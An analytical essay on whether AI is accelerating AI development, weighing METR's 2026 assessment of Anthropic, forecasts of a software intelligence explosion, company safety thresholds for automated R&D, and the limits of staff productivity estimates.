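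The choice of index matters at least as much. Suppose a model's time horizon rises over three years from one hour to two, then four, then 16. Measured in doublings, the last year's gain is twice the average of the previous two, so that year contains two years of progress. Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2 and 12, so the last year's gain is eight times the earlier average and the year contains eight years of progress.

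Real indices also differ. *METR Time Horizons* puts growth in time horizons at about threefold a year before 2024 and tenfold a year by early 2026, which is 2.1 years of the older progress in one. Todd found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026, which is 1.8 years of the earlier growth in one. The two figures are similar, but for different reasons. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and combined revenue growth sped up largely because Anthropic became a bigger part of the total.

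### Davidson and Houlden's forecast

Davidson and Houlden estimated that, once AI could do all the work of AI researchers, there would be about a 60% chance that better software alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They count each tenfold increase in effective compute as a year of progress, so three years of progress means software becomes a thousand times more efficient, and ten years means it becomes ten billion times more efficient.

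Their forecast has three uncertain inputs: the initial speed-up from automation, the distance to the ceiling on software efficiency, and r. They assumed that automation would at first make software progress between 2 and 32 times faster, with a median of 8.

The initial speed-up makes a large difference. If algorithmic efficiency had been tripling every year and the new pace stayed constant, the first year would bring:

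| Initial speed-up | Gain in software efficiency | Years of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9-fold | 1.0 |
| 8 | 6,561-fold | 3.8 |
| 32 | about 2 quadrillion-fold | 15 |

The pace would probably not stay constant. If r is 0.4, the bottom of their range, and λ is 1, an initial eightfold speed-up yields a sixfold gain in the first year, or 0.8 years of progress, because improvements quickly get harder to find. If r starts at their median of 1.2 and declines as progress nears a ceiling ten orders of magnitude away, the first year brings about four years of progress. The central case therefore modestly exceeds N = 3. The range for each input is based mostly on judgement.

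Nobody can test this forecast until a laboratory has fully automated its research. But progress could also speed up before then, and METR looked for such a speedup at Anthropic.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

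METR's access was unusually good but incomplete. METR saw benchmark scores for models that Anthropic had not released, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that METR neither asked to try the models nor got the chance. Anthropic could decline requests for information and redact anything that wasn't public. It removed more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying it could help other developers go faster.

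The measurement that remains public uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. METR compared the index's rise since October 2025 with its rise between March 2024 and October 2025. The table separates this measurement from the conclusions METR reached by weighing other evidence.

| Finding | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the index, compared with before | 1.9 times as fast (95% interval 1.5–2.8) | Measured from benchmark scores |
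| The same, under other analysis choices | 1.1–2.9 times | Measured, with different assumptions |
| The same, including models from all developers | 1.4 times | Measured |
| Speed of improvement on well-specified tasks | About twice as fast; 1.3 or 3 times would be no surprise | Judged, partly from redacted evidence |
| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | Judged, with substantial uncertainty |

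The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 is narrower than the real uncertainty. Brinsa points out that it covers only the error in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks. Most of the alternative assumptions METR tried fit the data about equally well.

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, so the comparison would understate Anthropic's progress.

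Taken at face value, 1.9 years of progress in one year falls well short of an explosion if N is 3 and just short if N is 2, though the interval includes 2. It is further from a software intelligence explosion, because Anthropic's hardware was also growing. If hardware growth supplied half of the old pace and continued unchanged, it accounts for 0.5 of the 1.9 years, and software accounts for the other 1.4.

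### What else could have sped up progress

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration. That counts against one explanation of Claude Mythos Preview's lead, a temporary burst of compute. Both Todd and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the model, had suggested this explanation. Outsiders can't check METR's conclusion because they can't see the data.

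Compute for experiments is a separate matter. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more compute to test their ideas. He uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Suppose AI triples the effective amount of labour and the company also triples research compute. Software progress then triples, and on a logarithmic scale labour accounts for 55% of the gain. If everything METR attributed to AI splits the same way, AI's share of the acceleration falls from 80% to 44%. Tadepalli also estimates that AI's share is below half.

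AI indirectly caused the gain if the company bought the extra compute because AI had made it worth buying. But this indirect effect doesn't help predict a software intelligence explosion, in which the company can't buy more hardware.

Hiring could have the same effect. One researcher told METR that it was probably the biggest factor. dprkay guesses that the number of capability researchers is growing by a factor of 1.5 to 2 a year. But staff growth also contributed to the old pace, so hiring can explain the speedup only if staff numbers started to grow faster or the new recruits were much better.

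A new training method may be the strongest rival explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist observes that OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it began to train models to reason by reinforcement learning. Nobody credited AI agents with that speedup, because they weren't good enough yet. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled in late 2025. If AI had caused a second doubling across the field, the leading models would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, but they aren't. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may have benefited from large-scale reasoning training later than OpenAI did.

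METR partly agrees with this argument. It also thinks that causes other than AI had a large influence in late 2025, but it claims that by October 2026 AI had become the main reason progress was still fast. Most of the evidence that would settle the disagreement is redacted, and Anthropic's own staff have no consensus on the question. dprkay found that one researcher's favoured explanation in METR's report was a non-AI factor that Anthropic had redacted.

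Finally, the benchmarks could be misleading. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* raises the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more for its internal benchmarks than for outside ones. METR adds that those benchmarks are increasingly saturated, which makes differences between the best models harder to measure. METR also warns that progress may have sped up only on well-specified tasks that a computer or a language model can grade.

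How much AI has multiplied progress depends on how much of the speedup is attributed to it. If the pace doubled and extra help from AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would have been 1.2 times the old one. The progress multiplier is then 2 compared with the earlier period, but 2/1.2, or about 1.7, compared with a world without the extra help. If AI caused 44% of the increase, the second multiplier is about 1.3.

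### The factor-of-two threshold

Anthropic has its own compression threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version in force since July 2026. It has two conditions:

1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The speed-up is plausibly due to AI automating that research, and not to faster growth in compute or other inputs.

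In its August risk report, which covered events up to 15 July, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but wrote that it had "not yet" reached twofold. Brinsa reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report.

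In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) that METR also thought the public report understated the acceleration overall.

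METR's estimate of 1.97 is too close to 2 to support a firm verdict either way. If its standard error were 0.3, there would be a 46% chance that the true factor was above 2. "About two, and we can't tell which side" would have been more accurate than "not yet", and would have given readers more warning.

By November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks it has already met it. Her reading is reasonable but not certain, because METR compared Anthropic's pace with an average that may have been unusually slow, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate. METR's estimate also covers well-specified tasks rather than capabilities overall, as the threshold requires.

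The most severe level in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires either a superhuman AI research scientist or a large speed-up. The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework has separate levels for acceleration and full automation.

| Company | Speed-up required | Compared with | Other route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2-fold, plausibly due to AI | Fastest sustained rate before AI helped much | None in this threshold |
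| OpenAI | 5-fold, for several months | 2024 | A superhuman research-scientist agent |
| Google DeepMind | "Substantially" faster, through the use of AI | Historical rates | AI can fully automate any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost |

OpenAI's speed-up threshold is the easiest of the three to turn into a test. OpenAI specifies a fivefold speed-up, a reference year and a minimum duration, and gives the step from its o1 model to o3 as an example of the kind of improvement to time. A test would still need an index to show that a later improvement is as large as that one. Fivefold is far above most current estimates, so a modest measurement error wouldn't change the result. But a warning at fivefold comes much later than one at twofold.

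Google DeepMind's acceleration level is too vague to fail a test, since people can disagree about what "substantially" means and which historical rates to use. Its automation level is easier to test. One could give a team's projects to AI agents for a few months and compare their results and cost with the team's, much as in Cotra's test of a closed loop. Anthropic's threshold is the only one of the three with a separate condition that excludes other inputs, but that condition is the hardest to check.

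### Why staff estimates are weak evidence

Companies can ask their employees how much faster AI makes them, which takes almost no effort. In informal polls on Anthropic's internal chat in October 2026, staff estimated that the best internal model sped them up about 12-fold on average. METR treated this as very loose evidence.

People can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down. In METR's randomised trial of early-2025 tools, 16 experienced open-source programmers completed 246 tasks, with AI allowed on only some of them. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed that it had cut their time by 20%. They thought they were working at 1.25 times their normal speed when the true figure was 0.84, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

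Applying the same correction to the Anthropic polls would reduce 12 to 8, which is still very large. But the error may differ for other people with much better tools. METR's later trials may err in the other direction because some programmers refuse to work without AI.

The wording of the question also matters. In METR's (2026) survey of AI use, the median reported gain was threefold in speed but only 1.4- to twofold in the value of people's work. These can differ because finishing a low-priority task in a tenth of the time adds little value. When asked the same question about different dates, people estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025 and a twofold gain for March 2026, and forecast a 2.5-fold gain for March 2027. The trend in such answers may be more useful than any single figure.

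METR found other faults in the staff survey that Anthropic used in its February 2026 risk report. The sample was small, the answer options were coarse, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. Averages can also hide large differences between respondents. In an exchange that wunan posted, one company's heaviest AI users report a median gain of twofold but a mean gain of more than threefold, so a few people must have given very high figures.

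"Four times as productive" has no agreed meaning. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from Redwood Research, suggests a strict definition. Anthropic would have to be indifferent between keeping its AI and trading it for employees who could do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The post calls a fourfold gain by that standard very unlikely.

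Records of output avoid some of these problems. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day as in 2021–24. Kwa (2026) argues that this implies coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' total output. For example, if coding and other work carry equal weight in a formula like Tadepalli's, and the other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate depends on a line of code being worth as much as before 2025. If agents write longer programs for the same purpose, the gain is smaller. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

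We couldn't infer how fast the models improve from personal productivity, even if we measured it perfectly. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more. Those experiments still need compute, and people had presumably skipped many of the extra ideas because they looked less promising.

### Cotra and Naam on the strength of the loop

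Cotra thinks METR's finding is a much bigger deal than a doubling suggests. She works backwards from it to find how much AI must be speeding up researchers:

1. If training compute grows as before, algorithms must improve more than twice as fast to double the growth rate of effective compute. She suggests 2.5 to 3 times, and uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty.
2. Research also needs compute for experiments. If labour and compute matter equally, labour must rise by the square of that figure, which is four- to ninefold.
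3. Faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. This brings her estimate to about tenfold.

Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the 12-fold that Anthropic's staff reported, but this may be a coincidence. The squaring in step 2 assumes that compute for experiments didn't grow faster than before. If both compute and labour tripled, as in the example above, that would be enough. Cotra describes her figure as very uncertain.

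If the acceleration compounds, her simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reaches a similar view and notes that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold this year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR was able to look for them.

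The technologist Ramez Naam disagrees in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI is helping to improve AI but estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects progress to remain extremely rapid by the standards of other technologies. But he argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that each further advance takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to keep up the present pace. He also cited the absence of visible acceleration, but he was writing in September, before METR's assessment, and that reason is now weaker.

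We can compare his estimate with METR's using the growth model from earlier sections. Let f be the strength of the feedback, r × m, so that progress sustains its own acceleration if f is above 1. Below 1, each improvement leads to f as much further improvement, then f² and so on. If human effort grows steadily, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency therefore settles at

1 + f + f² + ... = 1/(1 − f)

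times what it would be without the feedback.

| Feedback strength, f | Long-run pace of algorithmic progress |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times |
| 0.2 | 1.25 times |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.67 | 3 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 1 or more | Never settles |

Naam's estimate corresponds to an f between 0.1 and 0.2, meaning AI would make algorithmic progress at most 1.25 times as fast. If AI has instead made progress 2.5 to 3 times as fast, as Cotra infers, f would be about 0.6 to 0.67, and the loop would need to be only about one and a half times as strong to sustain itself. If hiring or compute for experiments caused part of that acceleration, f would be lower and closer to Naam's range. One year is too short for growth to have settled, so this calculation only checks whether the claims are consistent and doesn't measure f.

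Even an f of 0.8, too weak for self-sustaining acceleration, would give five times the usual algorithmic progress every year.

### A single step or a lasting loop

Suppose an index that used to rise by 15 points a year rises by 30 this year. At least three processes could produce that result.

| Process | Years of progress in year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One jump in level, then the old pace | 2 | 1 | 1 |
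| A lasting doubling of the pace | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| A pace that doubles every year | 2 | 4 | 8 |

One doubling can't distinguish them, since they are identical in the first year. METR has several models within that year, which helps somewhat. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone are consistent with a single jump when the Mythos models arrived. The internal models don't fit a single jump, and adding the newest ones raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay's combination of a jump and a steeper slope still fits. If the change began ten weeks after the first Mythos model, the new slope is 1.69 times the old one. On dprkay's reading, progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached double only recently.

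A second year of data should be much more informative. If the relative margin of error were the same as in METR's main estimate, the intervals would be roughly 0.8–1.5 for a return to the old pace, 1.6–2.9 for a lasting doubling and 3.2–5.9 for a second doubling. These intervals don't overlap, but the choice of analysis could make the last two cases hard to tell apart, and saturated benchmarks could hide the difference entirely.

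Even a lasting doubling would not show the cause, because reasoning training could produce a single, permanent rise in the slope without a feedback loop. A second doubling would be harder to explain this way, particularly if Anthropic's staff, training compute and research compute had all kept growing at their old rates. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment. If Anthropic published its research compute for 2025 and 2026, or even just the ratio between the two years, outsiders could test Tadepalli's explanation without waiting another year.
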